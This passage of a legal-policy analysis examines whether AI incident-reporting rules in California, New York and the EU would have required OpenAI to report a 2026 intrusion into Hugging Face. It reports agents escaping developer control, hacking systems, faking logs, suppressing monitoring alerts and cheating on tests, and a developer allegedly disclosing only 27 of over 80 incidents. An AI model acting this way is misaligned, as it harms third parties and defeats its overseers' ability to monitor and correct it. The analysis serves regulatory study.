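On the other hand, two of the three routes to catastrophe in SB 53 are a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control. The intrusion was both. The statute also requires only that the event demonstrate greater risk, not that it cause a disaster. If hundreds of agents can break into a company without anyone directing them, people have good reason to think a much worse attack is more likely than they had believed. OpenAI itself called the intrusion a "warning shot", and its technical report,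 as quoted by CyberScoop, described the agents' hacking abilities as "a critical shift in the security landscape".

SB 53 doesn't say what baseline to use for "materially increased". Compared with what most people believed in June 2026, the intrusion showed a large increase in risk. A developer that already expected its models to be capable of this could say it learned much less. It would be strange to excuse a company from reporting because it had foreseen the danger, while requiring a report from one that had underestimated its models, so a court should probably compare the model with earlier ones. Someone would still have to show that the increase was large enough to matter for disasters of the size SB 53 describes.

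OpenAI's best defence for not reporting is the lack of a specified baseline. The evaluation exclusion is a weaker defence, and the one based on the deception requirement has weakened since the investigators published their findings.

### California's answer and the problem of circularity

California's officials have taken a firmer view than the wording supports. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Bailey had already concluded that it would not have triggered reporting in any of the three states. Both reached this view before 26 August, when OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports and the evidence about the logs became public, although Snow's office may have had private information.

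Arnold and Llerena argue that this kind of problem is built into the law. Determining whether an event involved deception, or showed greater risk to the public, requires detailed information about it. Reports are supposed to provide that information, but SB 53 requires a report only if the event already appears to be a critical safety incident.

The criticism applies mainly to the deception category, since a developer can tell that someone has died without judging the model's motives. Arnold and Llerena also point out a different weakness in the first three categories: by the time an AI system has caused mass deaths or enormous losses, the government will have heard about it anyway.

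Even for deception, the law is not strictly circular, because a developer can find the facts that the law requires in its own records. But OpenAI's investigation took more than five weeks from the first alert to the published report, with help from METR, Redwood and the security company CrowdStrike. A less thorough developer might never find the faked logs, and so would have no reason to think it had to report. State officials can't see the logs, so they couldn't tell whether a developer that reported nothing had no incident to report or had not looked for one.

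The required contents of the report make this worse. The developer must give the date, a short description, whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident. A company that is still unsure whether it qualifies can't easily give those reasons without conceding that it does. SB 53 allows amended reports, but only to add information. Letting developers report a *possible* critical safety incident would solve much of the problem, but the statute doesn't clearly provide for this.

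SB 53 lets members of the public, not only developers, report critical safety incidents, so in principle Hugging Face could have reported the intrusion itself. But on 16 July it didn't know that a frontier developer was involved, and it had no access to OpenAI's logs. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but it doesn't have to review those from the public.

### The case for a high bar

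The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach that involves an AI company. AI agents often break rules. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such episode had to be reported, the office would have to search through thousands of reports for the few that mattered. Companies would also be penalized for careful testing, because those that tested their models most thoroughly would have the most to report.

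A broader definition might also have failed politically, leaving California with no reporting law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by SB 53's author, state senator Scott Wiener. A California State Assembly analysis described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". Wiener told KQED that he had worked hard to produce a meaningful bill that the governor would sign.

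SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. OpenAI could have described the intrusion in one of these summaries. But the summaries cover only risks that the company has assessed, and a quarterly document is not much use during an attack.

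These are good reasons to exclude routine cheating, but they don't justify a threshold so high that 700 agents can break into another company without the developer having a clear duty to tell the state. A report takes perhaps an hour to write, and SB 53 exempts it from public-records requests, so reporting a doubtful case is a small burden on the developer. California later alleged that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Even if other companies had similar numbers, the state would receive a few hundred short reports, which a small team could read.

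Some of the people who shaped the law are also unhappy with how it has worked. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion, though he has an interest in saying so. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill but now want SB 53 strengthened.

### Would the EU rules have required a report?

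OpenAI probably had to report the intrusion to the EU's AI Office, if the Commission is right that serious cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents. The Commission's wording may cover only attacks on the provider's own systems, but the agents also broke into OpenAI's research systems and gained full administrator access to one cluster. The EU rules don't depend on whether the agents were deceptive, so most of the argument over SB 53 doesn't apply to them.

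It is less clear that the AI Act applied to the main model. OpenAI never meant to release it, and the Act's duties apply to providers that place models on the EU market. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement weakens this argument if OpenAI had already made that model available in Europe. A court could also reject the Commission's reading, in which case OpenAI would have had to report only if the intrusion led to one of the four listed harms.

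According to Herbosch, OpenAI told the AI Office about the intrusion. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed a formal report under Article 55 or was only in informal contact with the Office, as in the RubyGems case. If the intrusion was a serious incident, informal contact would not necessarily satisfy Article 55, which also requires the provider to document what happened and report possible corrective measures.

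### California's investigation and lawsuit

California is investigating OpenAI under laws that have nothing to do with AI. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into the intrusion in September 2026 and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September. The California Department of Justice announced the subpoena the next day in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how attorneys general from other states, including Pennsylvania, also pressed the company for answers.

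On 16 November, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. Xinhua's account of the complaint mentions no claim that OpenAI broke SB 53 by failing to report.

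The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs and misled the public about its safety practices. OpenAI's own technical report supports the first allegation. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the report showed that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. On transparency, OpenAI allegedly told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, the state learned through an investigation of dozens of incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed publicly.

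Bonta is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum for a single unreported incident. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta is also asking for orders to stop the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from those practices, which may matter more to OpenAI.

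OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since July, including by publishing technical and independent reports. This is a fair point about the intrusion itself, on which OpenAI has published a great deal, but it doesn't explain the gap between 80 and 27.

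The complaint also cites an early October report in which OpenAI said that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This looks closer to SB 53's deception category than the Hugging Face intrusion does, because it directly concerns monitoring and internal use. To qualify, it would still have to involve deception and demonstrate greater catastrophic risk. SB 53 keeps incident reports out of public records, so outsiders can't look up whether OpenAI filed one. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the reports it has reviewed, without naming the companies.

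## What a provider must know before it has to report

Hugging Face disclosed the July intrusion on 16 July 2026, but OpenAI did not start investigating its own agents until an alert three days later. Whether a report is late depends on when the law treats the company as knowing about the incident. Deadlines under the AI Act and the Code of Practice run from awareness, and California's run from discovery. A company can't miss these deadlines for an incident it never finds out about, so it matters how hard the rules make companies look for incidents.

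### Awareness and suspicion

Suppose a patient dies in a hospital that uses an AI system to decide who needs urgent care. If a reseller supplied the software, the provider may read about the death without knowing that the hospital was a customer. Even if it does know, it may not know whether the system contributed to the death.

Article 73 sets two time limits. For most harms, the provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, it must report as soon as it suspects a link, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The provider must also report within 2, 10 or 15 days of becoming aware of the serious incident, depending on the harm, and can't wait for that deadline if it establishes the cause sooner.

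The final limit is less firm than it looks, because under the Act an event is a serious incident only if an AI system led to the harm. A provider can therefore argue that it knew about a death but was not aware of a *serious incident* until it learned that its system had played a part. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a likely causal link is enough, which weakens this argument, but the provider still needs some reason to connect the harm with its system. The draft is also inconsistent about whose awareness matters. Its main paragraph on deadlines mentions only the provider, while its paragraph on infrastructure refers to the "provider/deployer".

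The Code starts the deadline when a signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident. The signatory doesn't need proof that the model caused the harm. It must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model did. This starting point is clearer than Article 73's, but it can come much later. A company could follow news of a disaster for months before learning that its model had contributed.

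Neither the Act's definitions nor the Code's glossary explains what "aware" means, so it is unclear whether a company is aware of an automated alert that nobody has read, or of something that only one junior engineer knows. Neither text adopts a constructive knowledge standard, which would treat a company as aware of whatever it would have found with reasonable care. To apply that standard, a regulator would have to persuade a court to interpret "aware" that way.

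The European Commission's draft *Reporting Template* (2025) for high-risk systems has separate fields for the date when the provider detected the event and the date when it realised that the event was reportable. The template doesn't specify which date starts the deadline, but having both would give regulators some evidence, and they could ask the provider about a long gap. A provider that eventually decides an event is not reportable must give its reasons on the same form.

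### What signatories agree to watch

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* goes into much more detail about how companies should find incidents. In Commitment 9, Samwald, Bengio and the other independent experts who led the drafting cover methods, report contents and deadlines in turn.

Under Measure 9.1, signatories agree to review outside sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. They also agree to tell users, customers and other third parties which channels exist for reporting incidents to the company or directly to the authorities.

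Signatories promise to review news reports, but they promise only to "consider" a list of example methods from Measure 3.5, which covers monitoring after a model's release. These methods include collecting user feedback, setting up anonymous reporting channels, searching public forums and known malware, and logging the model's inputs and outputs in a way that protects privacy. A signatory has therefore not promised to keep logs, although they are usually much better evidence than news reports and only the company can keep them.

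Measure 3.5 is stricter about a company's own products. A signatory that builds its model into a product such as a chatbot must monitor the model there. But this duty begins only when the model goes on the market, whereas Commitment 9 covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, so this duty, the firmest monitoring duty in the Code, would not have covered that model.

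Signatories and the AI Office are still working out what good monitoring involves. At a meeting on 17 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure, they discussed how information about real-world use could improve systemic risk assessment, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### What goes into the report

Measure 9.2 lists nine things that signatories must track, document and report:

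1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately
2. the harm, and who suffered it
3. the chain of events that led to the incident
4. the model involved
5. what material exists that shows the model's involvement
6. what the signatory has done or plans to do in response
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do
8. the root cause, including the model's relevant outputs, the inputs behind them, and any safeguards that failed
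9. any patterns from monitoring that probably relate to the incident, such as data on near misses

The initial report needs only the first seven items. This is sensible because finding a root cause can take weeks, and the authorities may need to act sooner. But the last two items cover much of what outsiders wanted to know about the Hugging Face intrusion, including whether earlier events should have warned OpenAI.

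The Commission's template for general-purpose models follows this list. According to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025), the template is meant to make reporting more consistent and transparent. The law firm act legal pointed out that it has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. An official who receives a form without a root cause can't tell from the form alone whether the analysis is still to come.

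### The deadlines

The Code's deadlines mostly match those in Article 73, apart from the starting point.

| Event | Code: days after awareness of the model's involvement | Article 73: days after awareness of the serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including weight exfiltration | 5 | Not listed |
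| Death | 10 | 10 |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a rights infringement | 15 | 15 |
| Serious incident that is also a widespread infringement | No separate deadline | 2 |

A company gets twice as long to report a death as a theft of model weights, probably because the authorities can do more about the theft if they hear quickly. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, set no fixed deadlines but made this reasoning explicit. Under the draft, whether a delay was acceptable depended on how serious the incident was, whether it was still going on, and whether the AI Office or anyone else could respond.

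After the initial report, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. An incident is resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. The signatory decides when it has met this standard, but it gains little by delaying the decision because it must keep sending updates until then. Signatories can combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, so the AI Office may receive fewer reports than there were incidents.

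The American deadlines depend much less on the kind of harm. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. New York allows 72 hours. Illinois uses the same definition of a critical safety incident, so developers there will also have to determine when they have discovered one.

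New York's three-day deadline is shorter than any in the EU except the two days for infrastructure and widespread infringements, but it is not much use if it starts late. For the deception category, a developer might say that it had not discovered a critical safety incident until it knew that its model had deceived it and that catastrophic risk had materially increased. If discovery comes only at the end of an investigation as long as OpenAI's, the state could wait almost six weeks for the report.

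### Two providers and one incident

An invented case shows how this applies to companies that keep different records. On 1 March 2027, an AI agent doing maintenance for a large hospital deletes patient records that nobody can restore. The hospital cancels operations across the region, so the incident counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The hospital bought the agent from a software company, doesn't know whose model it runs on, and blames a faulty update.

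Providers A and B have both signed the Code, but only A keeps a privacy-protecting log of the commands its model issues through customers' agents. The table compares what happens if the model is A's with what happens if it is B's.

| Date in 2027 | If the model is Provider A's | If the model is Provider B's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The agent deletes the records | The agent deletes the records |
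| 3 March | An automated check flags a mass deletion | Nothing |
| 4 March | A newspaper covers the "faulty update" | A newspaper covers the "faulty update" |
| 5 March | An engineer matches the alert with the news report | Staff read the article and see no connection |
| 7 March | Initial report due | No deadline |
| 4 April | Four-weekly update due | No deadline |
| 20 April | A resolves the incident | Nothing |
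| 19 June | Final report due | No deadline |

Provider A's deadline is not entirely certain. If the automated alert on 3 March counts as awareness, the report is due on 5 March. Either way, A will clearly have to report, and its staff will spend weeks on the investigation. Provider B carries on as normal, and its deadline will never start unless someone outside the company traces the agent to B's model.

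Suppose a journalist does trace it, and contacts B on 10 June with convincing evidence. B then has until 12 June, 103 days after the deletion, to report. B can meet that deadline and honestly state that it doesn't know which commands the model issued. The report would contain almost nothing that the journalist didn't already know.

Article 73 would make it somewhat harder for B to remain unaware, because a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider. But the hospital in this example has not identified one. To do so, it would need to know that the AI agent, rather than an update, deleted its records, and B didn't keep the logs that could show this.

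### When did OpenAI become aware?

For the Hugging Face intrusion, the choice of standard could move the reporting deadline by two days. If the intrusion was a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI had five days to report it. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 19 July, when the alert led it to investigate, an initial report was due by 24 July. If it wasn't reasonably sure until its announcement on 21 July, the report was due by 26 July.

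Constructive knowledge would probably give an earlier date. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Under Measure 9.1, signatories should review media reports, and OpenAI had been running hacking agents that week, so a careful company might have checked its logs that day. The report would then have been due by 21 July. One could also argue that reasonable monitoring would have caught hundreds of agents during their attack on another company, in which case OpenAI should have known by 12 July and reported by 17 July.

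These dates differ by only nine days, but the agents were breaking further into OpenAI's research systems from 13 to 19 July. A standard that pushed the company to look sooner might have limited the damage as well as produced an earlier report. The warning signs in May and early July could not have started a deadline for reporting an intrusion that hadn't happened yet, but they affect how closely a careful company would have been watching.

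The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gave providers five days to report a cybersecurity incident, counted from when they became aware of the incident. The final version counts from when they become aware that their model was involved. If a victim has already made an attack public, this change can delay the deadline by several days, or indefinitely if the provider never connects the attack to its model.

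### Is there an exemption for information that nobody can track?

The final Commitment 9 does not exempt information that a provider has no means of tracking, though some wording in the earlier drafts came closer to doing so. Such an exemption would make the reporting duty nearly useless, because providers could avoid reporting by not building the means to track the information.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
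|---|---|---|---|
| Where to look hardest | Incidents that are "more feasible to identify" | No such preference | No such preference |
| Logs | Assess user logs "where applicable" | An example method, "where technically, legally, and commercially feasible" | An example method to consider |
| Chain of events | Describe it | Describe it "as far as it is reconstructable" | Describe it |
| Facts still missing | May note the gap | Must record the gap | Must record the gap |
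| Evidence needed | A confirmed suspicion | A suspected or likely link is enough for some harms | A reasonable suspicion is enough for all harms |
| Keep records for | 12 months | 36 months | 5 years |

The second draft's list of incidents that are easier to identify left out infringements of fundamental rights. This omission would have rewarded providers for being unable to see the harm that is already hardest to observe. The drafters dropped the passage after several stakeholders objected.

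In the third draft, the phrase "commercially feasible" came closest to an exemption for untracked information. Logging always costs something, so a company could have cited the cost as a reason not to do it. The final Code removes that excuse, but it also weakens the duty by replacing a commitment to *use* appropriate methods with one to *consider* the examples. On most other points, the text became stricter with each draft.

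Four qualifiers remain in the final version:

- Signatories report the nine items "to the best of their knowledge".
- They can redact information to the extent necessary to comply with other EU law.
- The level of detail should be "appropriate for the severity of the incident".
- The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances".

Redaction is fairly harmless. A provider can't remove something merely because it is embarrassing or commercially sensitive, and the officials who receive the report must keep it confidential. It also makes sense to match the detail in a report to the severity of the incident, although a provider may not know how severe an incident is until it has investigated. The exception to the deadlines is more of a problem, because the Code doesn't give examples of exceptional circumstances or require a signatory that reports late to explain them. A provider should be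 able to report late if a cyberattack disables its own systems, but not because its legal department is busy. The phrase "to the best of their knowledge" matters most, because it affects the content of every report.

### Does the provider set the limits of its own duty?

The worry about that phrase can be put as a short argument:

1. A provider has to report only what it knows, and it knows only what it tracks.
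2. The provider decides what to track.
3. So the provider decides how much it has to report.

If this is right, a company can reduce its legal exposure by keeping fewer records, and the most careful companies will file the most reports, as with Providers A and B above.

One reply is that providers cannot learn some facts. When a provider publishes its model's weights, anyone can run the model on a private computer, and the provider will see neither the inputs nor the outputs. Customers may also have good legal reasons to keep their data private. Even when the provider can see every request, it may not learn what happened afterwards. It might know that its model wrote code for controlling a pump, but not that the pump later failed and flooded a village. A law that required providers to report such facts regardless would punish them for not reporting what they could not have known.

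This is a good reason to have some qualifier, but it excuses less than it seems to. A company that publishes its weights can still search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of misuse, as Measure 3.5 suggests. It can log the kinds of commands a model issues without storing customers' documents. And this reason doesn't apply to what happens on the provider's own servers during its tests, where the Hugging Face intrusion began.

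A stronger reply is that Article 55(1)(c) requires providers to "keep track of, document, and report" serious incidents. Tracking is a duty in itself, so a provider that doesn't track incidents can break the law without ever missing a reporting deadline. The Commission can fine providers for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, which brings in something close to a standard of reasonable care. It could therefore fine Provider B for carelessly failing to set up a way of finding out about the hospital, without having to prove that B knew.

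It is less clear how much tracking the Act requires. A passage from its introductory text, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, states that a provider should keep track of an incident if its model causes one. Samwald and colleagues argue in the Code's introduction that providers need to start collecting relevant information before an incident, because it is often scattered and may have been lost or overwritten by the time the company becomes aware of the incident. They therefore reject the view, which a provider could take from the passage, that tracking starts afterwards.

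The Code also limits the freedom that words such as "consider" and "appropriate" seem to give. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a method doesn't qualify just because it is cheap or convenient. Measure 10.1 requires signatories to record their key decisions about managing systemic risk, which under the glossary includes incident reporting, and to show that record to the AI Office on request. The AI Office could therefore ask Provider B why it decided against logging, and B should have its reasons on record.

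This greatly weakens the premise that providers decide what to track, but it depends on the AI Office knowing whom to ask. If B files no report, the Office has little reason to examine B's logging. The drafters saw that the Office might lack staff and information. Their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit and an anonymous channel for employees to report problems. Such a channel matters because an engineer who knows that a company has switched off its logs may be the only person likely to tell anyone.

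The remaining reply is that signatories must record any missing information in their reports. As act legal puts it, the duty is "to report what is known, not to know the unknowable immediately". Recording gaps is useful because officials can ask about them and notice if the same company never seems to have logs. But this requires a report, and Provider B had none before 10 June.

The argument therefore misstates what EU law requires, though it describes fairly well what a company can do without being penalized. It applies with more force in California, because SB 53 imposes no general duty to track incidents. Large frontier developers must describe in their published safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The state can fine them for not following their own frameworks, but a company that promises little monitoring has few monitoring commitments to break.

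### Industry's case for flexible wording

Technology companies wanted more flexibility than the third draft of the Code of Practice gave them. Microsoft's German subsidiary set out its position in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which it sent to Germany's economy ministry on 8 April 2025 (German parliament's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025). Microsoft wanted mandatory reporting to cover only confirmed serious incidents. It argued that near misses had an unclear scope and went beyond the AI Act, and that a narrower duty would save limited resources for work such as responding to incidents. It also wanted the Code to suggest a range of monitoring techniques without requiring particular ones, partly because other provisions of the Act already regulate how people use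 AI systems.

Twelve European digital associations also called the third draft's reporting obligations too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and Adobe, welcomed the final version's "additional flexibility" in a statement (BSA, 2025).

Microsoft is right that the Code should not require a particular method for finding incidents. A company that runs its model only on its own servers can log everything, while one that publishes its weights has to rely on outside sources, so a single required technique would suit at most one of them. Techniques also change quickly, and detailed logs can contain private conversations and attract thieves. The final Code mostly follows this advice by giving examples of methods.

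The case for reporting only confirmed incidents is much weaker. A provider can take as long as it likes to confirm an incident, and may need information from the authorities or other companies. If Provider A had waited until it was certain about the hospital, its warning would have come too late to protect other hospitals with the same agent. The drafters rejected this proposal and extended the suspicion standard to all the listed harms.

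Microsoft's point about resources is also weaker for an initial report than for a full one, because a company needs to establish most of the first seven items anyway to deal with the incident. The root-cause analysis takes a lot of work, but it can come later.

### Telling a fair qualifier from an exit

Three questions help show whether a qualifier protects companies from impossible demands or lets them avoid their obligations: who controls the missing fact, whether the provider has to show why it was unavailable, and whether the authority finds out that something is missing.

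| Qualifier | Who controls the fact? | Must the provider show why it is missing? | Does the authority learn of the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To the best of their knowledge", for a model running on a stranger's computer | The stranger | No | Yes, if there is a report |
| "To the best of their knowledge", for a test on the provider's own servers | The provider | No | Yes, if there is a report |
| Redaction to comply with EU law | The provider, within legal limits | Not in the report, but a legal requirement must exist | Usually, since redactions are visible |
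| "Save in exceptional circumstances" | Depends on the circumstances | No | Only when the late report arrives |
| Logging where "commercially feasible", from the third draft | The provider | No | No |

The "commercially feasible" wording fails on all three counts, and the final Code is better without it. The redaction provision does well because it depends on a legal requirement that officials can check. The exception to the deadlines would be fair if signatories had to explain what was exceptional, and the AI Office could ask for that explanation without changing the Code.

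When a provider reports "to the best of their knowledge", the gaps in what it knows may or may not be its fault. A provider can reasonably write that it doesn't know what someone did with a downloaded copy of its model. But if it ran the model on its own servers and deleted the logs after a week, it is responsible for not knowing, and the AI Office should treat the missing logs as a possible breach of the duty to keep track.

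## Harm that builds up and harm narrowly avoided

A provider can keep perfect logs and still find nothing in them that it has to report. Most reporting rules describe a single event that happens at a particular time and ends in harm. Three kinds of event don't fit that description:

- cumulative harm, meaning many small harms with one cause, such as a faulty benefits system that underpays 50,000 people by €20 each
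- continuing harm, which affects a large population with no clear start or end, such as a chatbot that gradually makes some of its users more isolated
- near misses, such as an agent that gains control of a water company's pumps but loses its connection before it changes anything

| | AI Act and Code of Practice | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative harm | Scale can make harm serious, but no rule says which harms to count together | A catastrophe must come from one incident |
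| Continuing harm | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Near miss | No separate report | Not covered, apart from some deception of the developer |

### Adding up small harms

The AI Act refers to serious harm to "a person's health", so a thousand mild injuries don't obviously qualify. The European Commission takes scale into account in its draft guidance, but it doesn't tell providers what period to count over, or whether to count failures at different customers together. Sidhu and colleagues list among the open problems of incident reporting whether a recurring failure, or one model harming many people in separate deployments, is one incident or many.

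The Act's category of "widespread infringement" includes unlawful practices that harm people's collective interests in at least three member states at once. Under the draft, however, the category only shortens the reporting deadline for events that are already serious incidents. The Code's rule on combining similar incidents in one report also applies only if each incident is serious.

American law is stricter about adding harms together. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage count as a catastrophe only if they arise from "a single incident". If a model gave dangerous advice in 60 unrelated conversations and 60 people died, the deaths would not count as one.

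Continuing harm fits even less well. The Code asks for an incident's start and end dates, although these can be approximate. A signatory that treated a continuing harm as one long incident might never resolve it, and would have to update the AI Office every four weeks until it did.

### Where near misses appear in the Code

Samwald and colleagues define a near miss in the Code as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories don't have to report a near miss on its own. In the commitment on incident reporting, near misses appear only as an example of supporting data, which a signatory adds to its report on a serious incident if the near miss is probably connected to it. If an agent almost cuts off a hospital's power in March and succeeds in June, the AI Office may first learn of the March attempt from the report on the June incident.

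Elsewhere, the Code requires signatories to consider near misses when they identify systemic risks. A near miss can also be a reason for a company to reassess its safety framework or update its Model Report, in which it explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable. The company must send the Office the updated report within five business days of approving it.

The Office can therefore learn of a near miss without an incident report, but it may learn months later or not at all. A provider must file an early update only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the near miss has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. Otherwise it can wait for the regular update, which is usually due at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. The risk assessment behind that update must take near misses into account, but the Code doesn't expressly require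 the update to describe them. A company doesn't have to file a Model Report until it puts the model on the market. OpenAI's agents were already reaching the internet without permission before the Hugging Face intrusion, but these warning signs largely involved internal testing and training. A signatory in that position could reasonably believe that it had nothing to file about them until the intrusion itself.

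The Code defines near misses so broadly that a duty to report every one would be unworkable. Whenever a filter blocks a request for help with a weapon, a serious incident arguably could have happened but did not, and a large provider may block thousands of such requests a day. Finance and aviation have ways to collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI.

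### A stress test with ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to find out which events a reporting framework would miss. They designed their own framework from existing AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health and finance, and then applied it to ten incidents. It asks eight questions in order:

1. Did AI help to cause the event?
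2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military AI?
3. Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control of it?
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they should be assessed together?
5. What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)?
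6. Does containing it require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. If the event was a near miss, did it reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

A yes to the third question means immediate escalation, even if no one has been harmed. Otherwise, the answers lead to one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

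| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Chinese-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage; Grok produces non-consensual deepfakes; chatbot users suffer psychological harm; Russian military intelligence funds AI-written fake news; a Russian-linked network plants disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert | Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed; a coding agent publicly attacks a software maintainer who rejected its work |
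| Discard | Indian police disrupt an alleged ricin plot; Israel's military reportedly uses AI to select targets; OpenAI allegedly fails to warn the authorities about a user who later carries out a school shooting |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI played a clear part. In the espionage case, Anthropic had itself detected the campaign and knew which product the hackers had used, so the questions were fairly easy to answer. Gomez and colleagues escalated the case at question 3, though none of the three conditions obviously describes spies misusing a commercial coding tool.

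The framework had more trouble with cumulative and continuing harms, which it caught only by grouping many small events under question 4. Gomez and colleagues report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm passed the severity question once they assessed each as a group, but that neither met the severity scale's description of level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores. The decision to escalate therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' sense that the harm was severe.

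The Moltbook case shows how question 8 works. Researchers got into the database in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which software uses in place of passwords. The actual harm was level 2 or 3, but an attacker with the same access could have caused harm at level 4 or 5. Question 8 is narrower than the Code's definition of a near miss because it asks whether the event revealed a weakness that others share, and a blocked request for a bomb recipe usually doesn't reveal one.

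### How much the test proves

Gomez and colleagues chose the incidents, designed the framework and judged the results, so the test can't show that the framework is accurate. They chose cases to cover the Code's main areas of risk, and they acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind and that other assessors might have decided differently. They had built in questions about patterns and near misses, so it isn't surprising that the framework detected both. The test is more informative where the framework worked poorly despite its designers' efforts, as it did with severity.

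The ricin case is the most worrying one the framework discarded. The framework was supposed to escalate any AI help with a biological or chemical weapon immediately, but this case failed the first question because nobody had confirmed that the accused used AI, and he already knew some toxicology. That was the right result if AI played no part. But an AI company might have been able to find out by searching its logs, and nobody has a reason to search if the framework discards cases where AI involvement is unknown.

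A company may still need to report an incident classed as a "discard". The criteria in Gomez and Machado's *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* are meant to isolate incidents that need coordination across borders. A national reporting duty should have a lower threshold, since a regulator may want to know about many events that don't concern other countries.

The paper's criticism of existing laws is based on reading them, not on applying them to the ten incidents. The criticism holds up well for SB 53 but is too harsh on the AI Act, as the Grok case shows.

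### Grok's images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in real photographs. Gomez and colleagues report a peak of about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour and attribute the figure to the research group AI Forensics. It appears to come instead from Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher whose count Bloomberg used in *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026).

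Oh's figure was an average over 24 hours, so it wasn't necessarily the peak. It also covered "sexually suggestive or nudifying" images, a broader category than images made without consent. The other leading sites averaged 79 such images an hour in the same period, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

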